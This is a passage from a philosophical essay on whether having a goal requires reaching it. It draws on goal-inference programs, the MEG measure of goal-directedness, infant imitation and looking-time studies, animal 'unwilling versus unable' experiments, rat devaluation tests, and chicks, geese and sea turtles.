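Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also compared their program with people. Eight volunteers watched ten runs, six of them clumsy or failed, and judged at intervals which gem the agent wanted. The program's estimates had a correlation of 0.89 with the volunteers' average judgments, against 0.51 for a method based on the noisy-rational model. When an agent turned back to fetch a key it had passed, the volunteers and the new program soon picked the blue gem as its goal. The older method still gave the yellow gem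 a high rating, because it models walking back over old ground as just another slip. The sample was small, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe this as a pilot study. In a separate test, five people steered through mazes themselves. Three quarters of the way through a run, the program's first choice was right 79 per cent of the time, compared with a third of the time for guessing.

The program can treat an unreachable gem as a goal because its simulated agent estimates the distance to a gem by counting the squares across and down, ignoring walls and doors. Moving closer therefore counts as progress even when no route exists. The value of a move depends on this rough estimate, not on the agent's real prospects. The inference about the man and the locked door worked for the same reason.

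However, the program was given the map and only three possible goals. Reviewers quoted in NeurIPS's summary of the paper's review (2020) were concerned that it also needed information about how the agent plans. A failed attempt at one goal can look like a competent pursuit of another. An observer who assumed that the agent plans perfectly would conclude that it did not want the blue gem, since a perfect planner would not have wasted the key. We can use an agent's mistakes to infer its goal only if we already have some idea of the mistakes it tends to make.

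### A score for goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) propose a measure of how strongly a system's behaviour suggests that it is pursuing a given goal at all. They present this measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), as a formal version of Dennett's idea. They describe the goal by a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. For each average utility the system could achieve, they consider the most random behaviour that achieves it, to assume as little as possible about the system beyond how well it does. In the cases they study, this yields the noisy-rational model again, with a different β for each level of success.

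The score is the predictive advantage of the best-fitting β over pure chance:

MEG = max over β of the average of Σ [ln *P*β(action) − ln(1/*n*)]

The sum runs over the system's decisions, *n* is the number of actions available at each, and the average is over what the system actually does. MacDermott and colleagues describe a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. If it goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, its score is 0.19. If it always does, its score is 0.69, and if it chooses at random, its score is 0.

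We can also apply MEG to the man in the room. If each step nearer the door counts as one unit of utility, his ten steps score about 3.7, the natural logarithm of 40. MEG is thus the earlier calculation of odds on a logarithmic scale, with β chosen to fit the behaviour.

His score for the goal of getting out, though, is zero. MacDermott and colleagues prove that the same holds for any goal that a system's decisions cannot affect. If every way of behaving leads to the same average utility, the most random way of achieving that utility is to act entirely at random. The goal then predicts behaviour no better than chance, so no behaviour can earn a positive score.

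They introduce this result by saying that a system can never be directed towards something it cannot affect. Taken literally, that is a strong success requirement, under which the cat at the empty hole could not be trying to catch a mouse. Later they write, more carefully, that a low score shows a lack of evidence for goal-directedness, which need not mean that goal-directedness is absent. The proof supports only this second statement, since it concerns the score and assumes that value depends on the actual state of the world.

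Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, object with a similar case, in which a mouse searches for cheese where there is none. They argue that every strategy is then equally good, so the definition lets any agent count as directed at anything beyond its influence. That isn't quite right, because the score measures advantage over chance, and here no strategy has any. The problem is instead that a mouse searching desperately for cheese scores zero, just like a mouse with no interest in it.

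The mathematics implies a further success requirement, because a system can get a positive score only if its results differ from chance. MacDermott and colleagues show that increasing β improves the fit as long as the system's average utility exceeds the average the model predicts. At β = 0 the model predicts random behaviour, so if a system does exactly as well as it would by acting at random, the best-fitting β is 0 and the score is also 0.

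This makes MEG stricter than Dennett's account. The woman who always loses to the grandmaster does no better than someone who moves pieces at random, who would also always lose, so her score for winning is effectively zero. If she played beginners instead, her score would rise, although she would not have changed. MacDermott and colleagues recognise that the score depends on the system's situation, and they suggest that testing the system under altered conditions might separate true goals from spurious ones.

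Results worse than chance also earn a high score. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69, just like one that always runs towards it, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because both results are unlikely to be accidents, though they mention that one could make the first mouse's score negative. A system would then need to do better than chance to count as pursuing a goal. This is a far weaker requirement than frequent success, and the archer who hits a distant target once in fifty shots would meet it.

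Frequent success can even lower the score, because reaching an easier goal is weaker evidence of what the system was trying to do. In one experiment, MacDermott and colleagues trained programs to cross a small grid beside a cliff, and made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to two, three and then four in each direction. The programs behaved optimally every time, but their scores for reaching the goal were 37.8, 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9.

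### How badly one can play

Four years before MEG appeared, Shimi (2020) objected to tying goal-directedness to success. In the blog post *Focus*, Shimi argues that a bad player can be as directed at winning as a good one, using the example of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. If AlphaGo has the goal of winning because assuming so lets us predict that it will win, then it would no longer have that goal when playing AlphaZero, a stronger program that would consistently beat it. Shimi finds this implausible.

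Shimi proposed measuring "focus" instead, meaning how much a system is trying. A program rewarded for winning might learn various ways of playing, including bad ones early in its training. The closer a system's behaviour is to any of these, the greater its focus. A beginner who plays like a half-trained program can therefore have as much focus as a champion.

It is hard to decide how much training a program needs before we include it. If we include programs with no training, we include every possible way of playing, and everything has perfect focus. Shimi suggested requiring enough training for a program to have learned something about every position. In the comments on Shimi's post, Joe Collman replied that a program that had visited every position in Go would be extremely capable, and Shimi gave up the condition without finding a replacement. Rohin Shah, another commenter, agreed that goals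 don't require full competence, but raised a problem about knowledge. Suppose someone who loves sweet things bites into an unfamiliar fruit and finds it bitter. A program that had already tried everything would have left the fruit alone, so by this measure the bite counts against the person's wanting something sweet.

Shimi also conceded, reasonably, that some minimum competence may be necessary, since if you play badly enough, it becomes debatable whether you are trying to win. Under the noisy-rational model, that minimum seems very low. β need only be above zero, so that the agent is slightly more likely to do what it thinks will help. If the man in the room stepped towards the door 51 per cent of the time, an observer who knew this figure would typically need about 18,000 steps, rather than ten, to reach odds of 40 to 1. The man's goal would be very hard to detect because each step gives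 the observer so little evidence. He would still have the goal, because it requires only a tendency to choose certain actions, and he can have that tendency without ever getting through the door.

The difference between inability and lack of effort also matters for language models. Tom Everitt and others proposed a way to separate the two in 2025. As Rajcic and Søgaard describe it, the researchers test a model's abilities in controlled settings, calculate the best performance possible with those abilities, and compare that with what the model does. If a task has three independent parts, and a model gets each part right 80 per cent of the time when tested on it alone, it should complete about 51 per cent of such tasks. If it completes 50 per cent, it is doing nearly all it can, but if it completes 20 per cent, it has abilities that it isn't using. The comparison works only if the model uses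 its full abilities in the first tests, because otherwise its lack of effort will look like lack of ability.

### Does the score describe the system?

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score such as MEG shows how well a formal model fits a system, and a different model would give a different score. They point out that a mouse might want a particular piece of cheese, any cheese, or any food, and that someone has to decide which to test. If there are two mice, the best move for each may depend on the other's plans, and the calculations quickly become unmanageable.

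Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that looking inside a system would help identify its goal. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks on one of two tasks, then trained other programs to tell from a network's internal settings which task it had learned. These programs did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard take this to show that systems with the same goal can differ so much inside that the goal has no recognisable signature. But the settings determine everything a network does, so one could probably find out which task a network had learned by giving it examples of both. The failure of the two kinds of program they tried therefore doesn't show that the information was missing.

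The best reply to the main objection is that a model's fit depends on the system as well as on the model. An observer chooses which goal to test and what beliefs to assume, but the system's behaviour then determines the score. If the man in the room had taken nine steps away from the door and one towards it, the same assumptions would have given odds of about a million to one against his wanting to get out, instead of 40 to 1 in favour. The observer's choices are the same in both cases, so they can't explain the difference.

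Dennett similarly called belief "a perfectly objective phenomenon", but one that we can discern only by adopting the intentional stance. In a passage from *True Believers* that appears in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, he says that patterns in human affairs "impose themselves, not quite inexorably but with great vigor". The woman at the chessboard may save her queen by moving it, by blocking the attack or by capturing the attacker. The pattern is there in what she does, but an observer who knew only the physics would have no reason to group such different arm movements together.

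*Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979), a note from the files of the computer scientist John McCarthy, suggests a reply to the worry about kinds of cheese. It argues that concepts like belief have meaning only within approximate theories, and that demanding a precise test for every conceivable case needlessly destroys them. We can know that a mouse is after cheese without knowing whether it would accept cream cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves accept that the measures can be useful in practice if researchers state their assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings.

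The reply is less effective when two attributions fit equally well. We cannot tell from the man's ten steps whether he wants the bed or the water. But whether he would turn aside for a tap in the corner is already a fact about him, even if nobody ever installs one. For some pairs of goals there may be no such test, because both goals would lead the agent to act the same way under any conditions. Someone who holds, with Dennett, that having a goal consists in being predictable in a certain way must then say there is no fact about which of the two the agent has.

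## Experiments on attributing goals after failure

An observer could infer that the man at the locked door wanted to get out only by making assumptions about how often he makes mistakes and which goals were worth considering. Nobody gives infants these assumptions, but infants who watch an adult fumble with a toy often seem to know what the adult is trying to do. The best argument for the frequency requirement relies on the premise that behaviour is evidence of a goal only if observers have seen behaviour of that kind achieve it, and the infants' reactions help test this premise.

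### Finishing what an adult did not

The best-known of these experiments is in Meltzoff's *Understanding the Intentions of Others* (1995). Meltzoff built five toys that no child could have seen before, including a dumbbell that came apart if pulled hard and a string of beads with a cylinder to drop it into. Forty 18-month-olds were divided into four groups of ten. One group watched an adult complete the intended act three times with each toy. Another watched the adult fail three times; for example, a hand slipped off the end of the dumbbell, or the beads fell outside the cylinder. The adult showed no disappointment and said nothing about the task. Of the two control groups, one saw the adult handle the toys in other ways for the same length of time, and the other saw no demonstration. Every child then had 20 seconds with each toy.

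The children who had seen only failures completed the act in 40 of 50 trials, and those who had seen it done completed it in 38. The two control groups completed it in 10 and 12. On average, the children who had seen failures took about five seconds from touching a toy to completing the act, which left little time for trial and error. Eight of these ten children succeeded with the first toy, so they did not need to get used to the adult's mishaps.

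Perhaps the toys gave the answer away. A child who sees beads hanging at the rim of a cylinder may notice that they would fit inside, without any thought of what the adult wants. Huang, Heyes and Charman, in *Infants' Behavioral Reenactment of "Failed Attempts"* (2002), tested this with copies of the same toys, using forty 19-month-olds in one experiment and forty 17-month-olds in another, again in groups of ten. In one new condition, a screen hid the adult's actions, so that the infants saw each toy only before and after the act. In the other, the adult held the parts of the toy about a centimetre apart for ten seconds and then put them back. (With the dumbbell, the adult just held it still.)

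| What the infants saw | Meltzoff, 18 months | Huang and colleagues, 19 months | Huang and colleagues, 17 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| The completed act | 76% | 76% | 70% |
| Three failed attempts | 80% | 54% | 44% |
| The toy before and after, with the act hidden | – | 48% | 39% |
| The parts held close together | – | – | 48% |
| Other handling of the toy | 20% | 25% | – |
| No demonstration | 24% | – | – |

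The percentages are the share of trials in which infants completed the act within 20 seconds. Infants in the new conditions did about as well as those who had seen failed attempts. Huang and colleagues also looked at what the infants did first with each toy. After failed attempts, the first action was the intended one in 32 per cent of trials in one experiment and 24 per cent in the other, against about 60 per cent after a successful demonstration. If the infants had worked out the adult's goal and wanted to carry it out, it is surprising that they so often began with something else.

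These results weaken Meltzoff's interpretation but don't refute it. With ten infants in a group, a gap of 54 to 48 per cent is compatible with a true advantage of about 30 percentage points for the infants who saw failures. The infants in the screen condition also saw the finished result, which the infants who watched failures never did, so their success shows only that infants can learn what to do in more than one way. And an adult who holds a string of beads over a cylinder for ten seconds looks much like someone about to lower it in, so that condition may have conveyed an intention as well as a fact about the toy.

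Huang and colleagues argue that infants who copy intentions should also have copied the adult's other handling of the toys, since the adult did that on purpose. Their infants rarely did so, but nine of the ten children in Meltzoff's equivalent group copied at least one of these pointless movements, so the argument fits their results better than Meltzoff's. An independent replication by Francesca Bellagamba and Michael Tomasello in 1999 is more favourable to Meltzoff. In it, 18-month-olds completed the act in 72 per cent of trials after seeing failed attempts, and less often after seeing only the end result. Infants aged 12 months seldom completed it after seeing failed attempts.

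### The same slip, made by a machine

Meltzoff's second experiment used only the dumbbell. Thirty 18-month-olds watched a woman's hand slip off the end of it, and thirty watched a small box with two mechanical arms, whose pincers pulled at the same places and slipped off in the same way. Sixty per cent of the children who had watched the woman pulled the dumbbell apart, compared with 10 per cent of those who had watched the machine.

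If seeing the ends pulled outward were enough to show children what a dumbbell is for, the machine should have worked nearly as well as the woman. Inattention can't explain the difference, because both groups watched for more than 98 per cent of the demonstration. But 18-month-olds may be less inclined to copy machines, whatever they think the machine is doing, and the experiment didn't test this by including a group that saw the machine succeed. The machine may also have put children off, since only 3 of 30 pulled the dumbbell apart after watching it, compared with 6 of the 20 control children in the first experiment, though with so few children that difference could easily be chance.

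The results also bear on the system-property theory, on which having a goal depends only on patterns of behaviour. The children responded very differently to two things that moved alike, which suggests that they don't judge by movement alone. But three slips of a pincer show very little plasticity or persistence, so a system-property theorist needn't credit the machine with a goal. A fairer test would use a machine that kept changing its grip until the dumbbell came apart.

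### Does understanding of success come first?

Infants under a year old are too clumsy for most of these tasks, so researchers measure where they look. Brandone and Wellman (2008), in *You can't always get what you want*, relied on the fact that infants grow bored with a repeated event and look longer at one that surprises them. Infants of 8, 10 and 12 months repeatedly watched a man reach in an arc over a barrier for a ball. Some saw him get the ball, and others saw him miss it. After the barrier was removed, he sometimes reached straight for the ball and sometimes made the same arc as before.

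An infant who has noticed only the man's movement should be more surprised by the straight reach, because it is new. One who thinks he wants the ball should be more surprised by the pointless arc. After watching successful reaches, 8-, 10- and 12-month-olds all looked longer at the arc. After watching failed reaches, the 10- and 12-month-olds still did, but the 8-month-olds looked equally long at both.

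The result for successful reaches is well supported, with much more evidence behind it than the result for failed reaches. In earlier studies, infants who saw an agent go round an obstacle to reach a target expected the agent to take the direct route once the obstacle had gone. They did not expect this if the obstacle had never been in the way. Baillargeon, Scott and Bian (2016) report that many laboratories have replicated these findings, and they include Brandone and Wellman's study among the replications.

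Brandone, Horwitz and colleagues returned to the question with an eye tracker in *Infants' goal anticipation during failed and successful reaching actions* (2014). They showed the same reaches ten times in a row to 28 eight-month-olds, 28 ten-month-olds and 25 undergraduates, and recorded whether participants looked at the ball before the hand got near it. About half of each group saw only successes, and the rest saw only failures.

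On the first showing, only the undergraduates looked ahead to the ball. Both the 8-month-olds and the 10-month-olds began to do so after seeing the man succeed. Among the infants who saw him fail, the 10-month-olds began to look ahead, but the 8-month-olds looked at the ball late or not at all.

The 10-month-olds and the undergraduates looked at the ball less and less as the failures continued, in 69 per cent of the second to fourth showings but only 33 per cent of the last three. Brandone and colleagues suggest that they were reassessing the action and the man's goal. But a look ahead to the ball may express a prediction about where the hand will arrive, and a viewer who has seen nine misses can expect a tenth without doubting that the man wants the ball. The eye-tracking data can't show whether viewers stopped attributing the goal to him or only stopped expecting him to reach it. Similarly,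 someone watching the chess player who always loses to a grandmaster might decide that she isn't trying to win, or might only stop expecting her to.

The failing man also looked at his empty hand with disappointment, while the successful man's expression was neutral. An infant could have used the disappointed expression as a clue that something had gone wrong. Meltzoff's adult gave no such clue, so the older children must have recognized the goal without it.

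Kiley Hamlin, George Newman and Karen Wynn reported in 2009 that 8-month-old infants infer unfulfilled goals, even when the physical evidence is ambiguous. This conflicts with the conclusion that 8-month-olds can't yet do so, but not necessarily with the observations behind it, because infants can show an ability in one task and not in another. The man's arc over the barrier may have been harder to interpret, because infants had to understand the detour as well as the miss. In the eye-tracking study, only 13 infants of 8 months saw the failed reaches, and a group that small can easily fail to show an ability that many of its members have.

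In other studies, an adult doesn't hand over a toy, either because she is unable to and drops it or because she is unwilling and teases the infant. Brandone and colleagues recount that infants of 9, 12 and 18 months reached, banged and looked away more when the adult was unwilling, and that later work extended this to 6-month-olds. The 6-month-olds were two months younger than the infants who failed in Brandone and colleagues' own experiments.

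*Core Intuitions of Psychological Non-Contradiction* (2026) tested whether infants assume that a person would not obstruct their own reach. In the experiment, 9-month-olds watched a hand line up three blocks and reach for a fourth before a second hand obstructed it. A screen hid the hands' owners. In the control version, the researchers edited out the fourth block, so the hands moved just as before but the second hand didn't keep the first from getting anything. The test depends on infants seeing that the first hand's reach was aimed at a block it didn't get, but they had already watched that hand collect three others.

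None of these studies found infants who understood a failed action but not the successful version of it. In harder tasks, older infants also understand the successful action before the failed one. According to *The Development of Infants' Sensitivity to Behavioral Intentions*, 12-month-olds expected a climbing shape to prefer another shape that had helped it up a hill, but not one that had tried to help and failed. Adults had no difficulty with the same film of failed help. All ten who described it mentioned helping, and eight mentioned the failure.

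Infants probably recognise success earlier than failure, or at least more easily, though the age at which they recognise failure is unsettled. The order is unsurprising, because a completed reach shows which object the hand ends up holding, whereas after a failed reach the infant has to work out which object the person was reaching for. But this order of learning doesn't support the claim that having a goal requires sometimes reaching it. Children may also learn what a bird is from birds that fly, even though a bird need not fly.

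### Unwilling or unable

Apes can't say what they think a person is trying to do, but their behavior can show whether they think it is worth waiting. In *'Unwilling' versus 'unable'* (2004), Call, Hare and colleagues had a person repeatedly give a chimpanzee food through a panel, but on some trials the person didn't hand it over. Sometimes the person was unwilling, and stared at the food, ate it or teased the chimpanzee with it. Other times the person was unable, for instance because they dropped the food on the way. According to *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes*, the researchers paired each unwilling action with two unable ones that closely matched it in how the food moved and where the person looked.

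The chimpanzees got no food either way, but without any training they produced more behaviour and left the testing station sooner when the person was unwilling. If they had been responding only to the outcome, they should have behaved the same in both cases.

Matching the actions makes it difficult to explain the difference by an obvious feature of the movements, but they can't match completely if one is to look clumsy and the other spiteful. A chimpanzee that lives among people may have learned that fumbled food usually arrives in the end and that food waved about usually doesn't, in which case it would be predicting food rather than attributing a goal. *Dogs distinguish human intentional and unintentional action* raises a similar possibility, that dogs' idea of human goals rests largely on trial and error.

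In *Unwilling or unable?*, Völter, Lonardo and colleagues (2023) ran two preregistered experiments, using machine learning to track dogs' movements in three dimensions. The dogs were more impatient with a person who was unwilling to give them food than with one who was unable to. This makes it less likely that the original result was a fluke or depended on an observer's impression of the animals. But pet dogs have had years of practice at guessing whether a person will feed them, so learning could still explain the difference.

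The two explanations may be closer in practice than they seem. An animal has reason to care whether a person is trying to feed it partly because people who try usually succeed eventually. It would make sense for animals to notice goals mainly where goals and results tend to go together. That would explain why observers connect having a goal with reaching it, even if the connection isn't part of what a goal is.

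### Chases without a catch

Adults will attribute a goal to a disc moving on a screen. In a typical experiment, several discs move about, one of them (the "wolf") pursues another (the "sheep"), and viewers have to detect the chase. They can do so even if the wolf never catches the sheep. In 2009 Tao Gao, George Newman and Brian Scholl varied how far the wolf could stray from the direct line to its target, which they called the "subtlety" of the chase. At 0 degrees the wolf always heads straight for the sheep, while at 90 degrees it can move in any direction that doesn't take it further away. Viewers found the chase harder to detect when the pursuit was less direct.

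Indirect pursuit can still be quite effective. If the wolf is equally likely to take any direction within an angle θ of the direct line, and the sheep stays still and is some way off, the wolf closes the distance at an average fraction of its speed equal to

(sin θ)/θ

with θ in radians. That is 95 per cent at 30 degrees and 64 per cent at 90 degrees. So a wolf that would reach a motionless sheep in 10 seconds by the direct route would take only about 16 seconds at 90 degrees, although its path would look much less like a chase. What people see seems to depend on how directly the wolf moves, which is only loosely related to whether it would get there.

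People also make the opposite mistake. Gao and colleagues later replaced the wolves with darts. According to *Life is in motion (through a chick's eye)*, people spotted a chase quickly when the dart pointed at its target and much less well when it didn't. They also had the impression that darts were interacting with a dot if the darts kept pointing towards it, even when the darts were moving at random. These darts had no tendency to approach the dot, so by any success requirement, however weak, they weren't chasing it.

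People have to look for a chase rather than seeing it by reflex when a few cues are present. In *Linking perceptual animacy to attention*, each additional object on the screen slowed the search for a chase twice as much as it slowed the search for objects of the same colour. *Realistic and complex visual chasing behaviors trigger the perception of intentionality* (2023) reports that people are better at picking out the disc being chased than the disc chasing it. Perhaps they notice that two movements are related before they work out which disc is chasing the other.

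*Perception of animate motion in dogs* (2025) describes studies in which 5-month-old infants, adults and dogs saw a chase on one side of a screen and shapes moving independently on the other. All three groups soon turned their attention to the independent shapes. The suggested explanation is that they recognised the chase quickly and moved on to the side they hadn't yet understood. But they might equally have found the independent shapes more interesting because their movements were harder to predict, which wouldn't require thinking that anything had a goal.

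### What an observer must have seen before

Most experiments with infants repeat an action many times, so it is difficult to tell whether infants infer an outcome or recognise one they have already seen. *Inferring the Outcome of an Ongoing Novel Action at 13 Months* (Southgate and Csibra, 2009) therefore showed 13-month-olds a single animated chase. Brandone and colleagues count this study among those in which infants interpreted an unfinished action in terms of an end they had not seen. Meltzoff's children likewise identified the intended act with the first toy, though they had never seen anyone complete it. An observer can therefore attribute a goal without having seen this agent succeed, or anyone succeed at this particular act.

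The observer also doesn't seem to need personal experience of success. Woo and colleagues (2023), in *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches*, found that infants too young to reach for things still treat other people's reaches as directed at a goal. This finding challenges the view, held by some researchers, that infants understand an action by matching it to movements they can make themselves, although infants who are better at an action do tend to be better at anticipating its goal in others. When a hand goes to a toy on the left, infants who can't yet reach leave open whether the goal is the toy or the place. Experience of reaching may help them choose between the two.

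No experiment has tested observers who have never seen actions succeed. By 18 months, children have seen many things pulled apart and many things put into cups, and even a 10-month-old has often seen people reach for objects and get them. Brandone and colleagues suggest that this experience could explain the difference between their two age groups, although they find it puzzling that it would affect only failed reaches. A defender of the premise that observers must have seen "behaviour of that kind" succeed can therefore keep it by counting every pull or reach as the same kind. But the premise then gives little support to the frequency requirement. If observers can tell what an adult is trying to do with a new toy from other people's successes with other objects, they can recognise a goal that nobody has ever reached.

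### Goals that nobody had

Meltzoff mentions in a footnote that the adult who kept failing with the toys was only trying to look as though he was trying. If the children thought he wanted to pull the dumbbell apart, they were wrong. Someone out of the children's sight also worked the arms of the machine with pincers by hand, so a person was deliberately producing the failure in both demonstrations, though the children reacted to the one that looked like a person. In the other experiments, the person who dropped the chimpanzee's food presumably did it on purpose, and the man who reached over the barrier could surely have got the ball.

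These experiments use pretended failures because researchers need every child to see the same one. As a result, observers can confidently attribute a goal that the agent doesn't have, as people also do with randomly moving darts. Evidence about when people and animals attribute goals can't by itself show whether the attributions are true. It also can't show that they are generally false, since someone can pretend to try only if real trying has a recognisable look.

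Researchers can check how often such judgments are right only if they have another way of knowing the goal, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues did for the volunteers who steered through their mazes. They can assign people a goal or ask about it afterwards, and can usually expect them to cooperate. A salmon can't take instructions or answer questions, so researchers have to change its circumstances and see what it does.

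## Animals whose behaviour misses its end

A rat presses a lever and gets a food pellet. It may be pressing to get the food, or it may just have a habit of pressing when it sees the lever. Counting its successes won't show which, because a rat with the habit could earn as many pellets as a rat with the goal. Psychologists therefore change something about the food and see whether the pressing changes too.

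### Pressing for food that never comes

Anthony Dickinson, whose criteria Okasha discusses, counts an action as goal-directed only if it is sensitive both to whether the animal currently wants the outcome and to whether the action causes it. This notion is narrower than Nagel's or Mayr's. An insect flying towards a light has a goal on their accounts, but by Dickinson's standard it is probably just responding to the light.

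The test for wanting is outcome devaluation. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes the first experiment to show a devaluation effect using illness, which Adams and Dickinson published in 1981. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets. Then, away from the lever, they gave some rats pellets followed by an injection that made them ill. After several rounds, these rats ate fewer pellets. Other rats also had pellets and injections, but not together. All the rats could then press the lever again, but it no longer delivered anything. The rats that had learned to dislike the pellets pressed less than the others.

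The last step has to take place without food. If pellets arrived, their nasty taste could punish the pressing directly, which would weaken even a habit. Because none arrived, no rat had ever pressed the lever and got a pellet it disliked. To press less, a rat had to combine two things it had learned separately: that pressing brings pellets, and that pellets are nasty.

Balleine and colleagues ran a more complicated version with 16 thirsty rats. To get sugar water, a rat had to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever. Eight rats had the injection straight after their only session with sugar water, and the other eight had it six hours later, too late to put them off the sugar. During that session the two groups performed the final action at similar rates, 6.9 and 6.5 times a minute. The next day, in a half-hour session without sugar water, the rats injected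 straight away performed the final action less often than the others. A difference that large would arise by chance about four times in 1,000. The two groups performed the first action equally often.

A second experiment, in which all the rats had the injection straight away, suggests why. Half of them then tasted sugar water again before the test, and they performed the first action less often than the rats given plain water. It seems that a rat may have to taste the sugar again to learn that it no longer likes it, and until then it will take the first step towards something it would reject. This counts against the idea that an animal's goal is whatever would satisfy it. It fits better with Pober's view that desire depends on predicted reward, since the prediction can be out of date.

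In all these tests, the researchers look for the goal when no rat can reach it. If a rat had to be succeeding now to have the goal, neither group would have it, and a difference in what they wanted couldn't explain why they pressed different amounts. But the tests don't show that a goal can exist without past success, because the rats were trained by succeeding. A rat that had never got sugar by pressing would have no reason to expect any. Devaluation, at least in this form, therefore can't be used to look for a goal that an animal has never reached.

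### Habits, and food that comes anyway

A habit can develop through the same training as a goal-directed action, but it persists when the animal no longer wants the outcome. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice with limited training pressed less for a flavoured drink after 45 minutes of free access to it, as expected if they were pressing to get it. Longer training tends to make animals less sensitive to such changes, and amphetamine can speed this up. In *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure*, rats given amphetamine before training learned to dislike their food. They then visited the food tray less than other rats did, which indicates that the food had lost its appeal, but they pressed the lever just as much.

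Those rats had earned food by pressing throughout their training, so frequent success is not enough for a goal in Dickinson's sense. Papineau could agree that the rats formed the habit because of the food and still deny that they want any. His theory might seem to make food the object of the pressing even now, since learning preserved the pressing because it brought food, but the theory is about desires, and a habit need not involve one.

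Contingency degradation tests whether the animal is sensitive to what its action causes. *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation* gives the usual measure:

ΔP = P(outcome given the action) − P(outcome given no action)

Suppose a rat gets a pellet in 5 per cent of the seconds in which it presses and never otherwise. ΔP, the difference between the two probabilities, is then 0.05. If the experimenter starts giving pellets in 5 per cent of the other seconds too, ΔP falls to zero. Food follows a press as often as before, and the rat gets more food overall, but pressing no longer makes food more likely. According to *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals*, animals in such experiments become less likely to perform the action.

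If the rat responded only to how often food follows a press, it would have no reason to change. Its behaviour seems to depend on whether food comes more often when it presses than when it doesn't, much as judging an archer requires knowing how often an arrow would hit the target by chance.

Okasha thinks requiring this kind of causal learning is too strict. An animal could act on something like beliefs and desires without being able to learn a new connection between an action and its result. Failing the contingency test would then show that an animal can't learn a certain kind of fact, but the animal could still have a goal.

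### The food cup that ran away

Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, describes an experiment with 40 hungry chicks, each placed alone in a narrow runway with a food cup it already knew. For half of them, a machine moved the cup in the same direction as the chick and twice as far. If a chick 7.6 cm from the cup walked 5 cm towards it, the cup moved 10 cm away, leaving a gap of 12.6 cm. The chick could reach the food only by walking 7.6 cm away from it, while the cup travelled 15.2 cm and caught up.

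Each chick had ten one-minute trials a day for ten days. The control chicks, whose cup moved half as far as they did, nearly always reached it.

| What moved | Trials in which the chick reached the cup, when it moved twice as far | When it moved half as far |
|---|---|---|
| The cup and everything else the chick could see | 22% | 94% |
| The cup alone | 35% | 99% |

In most of the failures, the chicks drove the cup away by chasing it. Like the machine that overshoots a moving light, a chick kept heading for its target while making each error larger. When Hershberger switched the machinery off at the end, the same chicks reached the food in at least 97 per cent of trials. It is usually hard to check whether an animal would have succeeded without an obstacle, but Hershberger did so with the same chicks that had been failing.

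When only the cup moved, some chicks learned to walk to a piece of glittering tape on the wall, where the cup would meet them, and then turn and eat. But as they improved, they began to turn too soon, which sent the cup away again, and they ended up running in circles after it. One chick in the other group learned to step sideways with its head up, ignoring the cup, until the tape was directly in front of it. It succeeded in 54 of its last 60 trials, but if it lowered its head at the wrong moment, it chased the cup like the rest.

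Hershberger takes the results to show that a chick intends to see the cup loom larger and that its legs automatically do whatever normally brings this about. Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff suggested that reaching the cup in about 30 per cent of trials might be enough to maintain a chick's belief that approaching it brings food. In their reply, *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, Heyes and Dickinson (1995) deny that such approaches are rational actions.

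Heyes and Dickinson reply with the record of a pigeon that had learned that a small visual signal meant food was coming, and so pecked at the signal. They then arranged that any peck would cancel the food. The pigeon pecked, got nothing, and gradually stopped. Food then followed the signal again, and the pecking returned. This cycle occurred twice in 40 trials. If the bird pecked because it believed that pecking brought food, getting food by *not* pecking should have weakened that belief, yet it restored the pecking.

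The pigeon's record is good evidence that it doesn't choose to peck as a means of getting food. A related experiment supports this. Researchers force-fed chicks from hatching, so the chicks had never approached or pecked at food and couldn't have learned from their own successes that pecking brings food. They still approached and pecked a light that signalled food, and made drinking movements at one that signalled water.

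The chicks in the runway may still have had a goal. They were hungry, they headed for the cup from wherever they were, and some tried roundabout routes and sudden lunges. This suggests they were directed at the food, even if chicks approach it automatically and can hardly help doing so. The argument that they weren't acting rationally is about their means, and a chick can be wrong about how to reach the cup, or have no view about it, and still be trying to get there.

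### A goose, a turtle and a beetle

In 1938 the ethologists Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen published a study of how a greylag goose retrieves an egg that has rolled out of her nest. She stretches out her neck, hooks her bill over the egg and draws it back towards her breast, moving her bill from side to side to keep it from slipping away. If someone removes the egg after she has started, she often goes on drawing her bill back to the nest with nothing under it, but without the sideways movements.

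Those sideways movements were corrections, and they depended on the egg. The backward pull didn't, but that is weak evidence that its goal was just to complete the movement, because some actions are too fast or too fixed to stop. A man throwing a dart will finish his throw even if someone removes the board at the last moment, and he was certainly aiming at the board. We would learn more from what the goose does next. If she looks for the egg, getting it back was probably her goal. If she settles down exactly as she would with the egg back in the nest, she may only have been trying to complete the movement.

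Sea turtle hatchlings usually emerge from their nests at night and crawl straight to the sea. On a dark beach, the sky is normally a little brighter over the water than over the land, so researchers proposed that hatchlings head for the brightest horizon. Lohmann and Lohmann (1996), in *Orientation and open sea navigation in sea turtles*, report that this explanation is at best incomplete. When loggerhead hatchlings had to choose between a low, dim horizon and a higher, brighter one, they went towards the low one. They don't just follow a fixed compass direction either, since turtles carried from the east coast of Central America to the west coast still crawled towards the sea.

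Limpus and Kamrowski (2013) argue in *Ocean-finding in marine turtles* that hatchlings head for the lowest horizon and use brightness only to choose between equally low ones. This would explain why some go the wrong way even by day, or where there are no artificial lights. On their account, street lamps and hotels lead hatchlings astray by hiding the real horizon, leaving the lights as the only "horizon" they can see. Pendoley and Kamrowski (2015) also found that the height of the horizon matters when there are lights on land.

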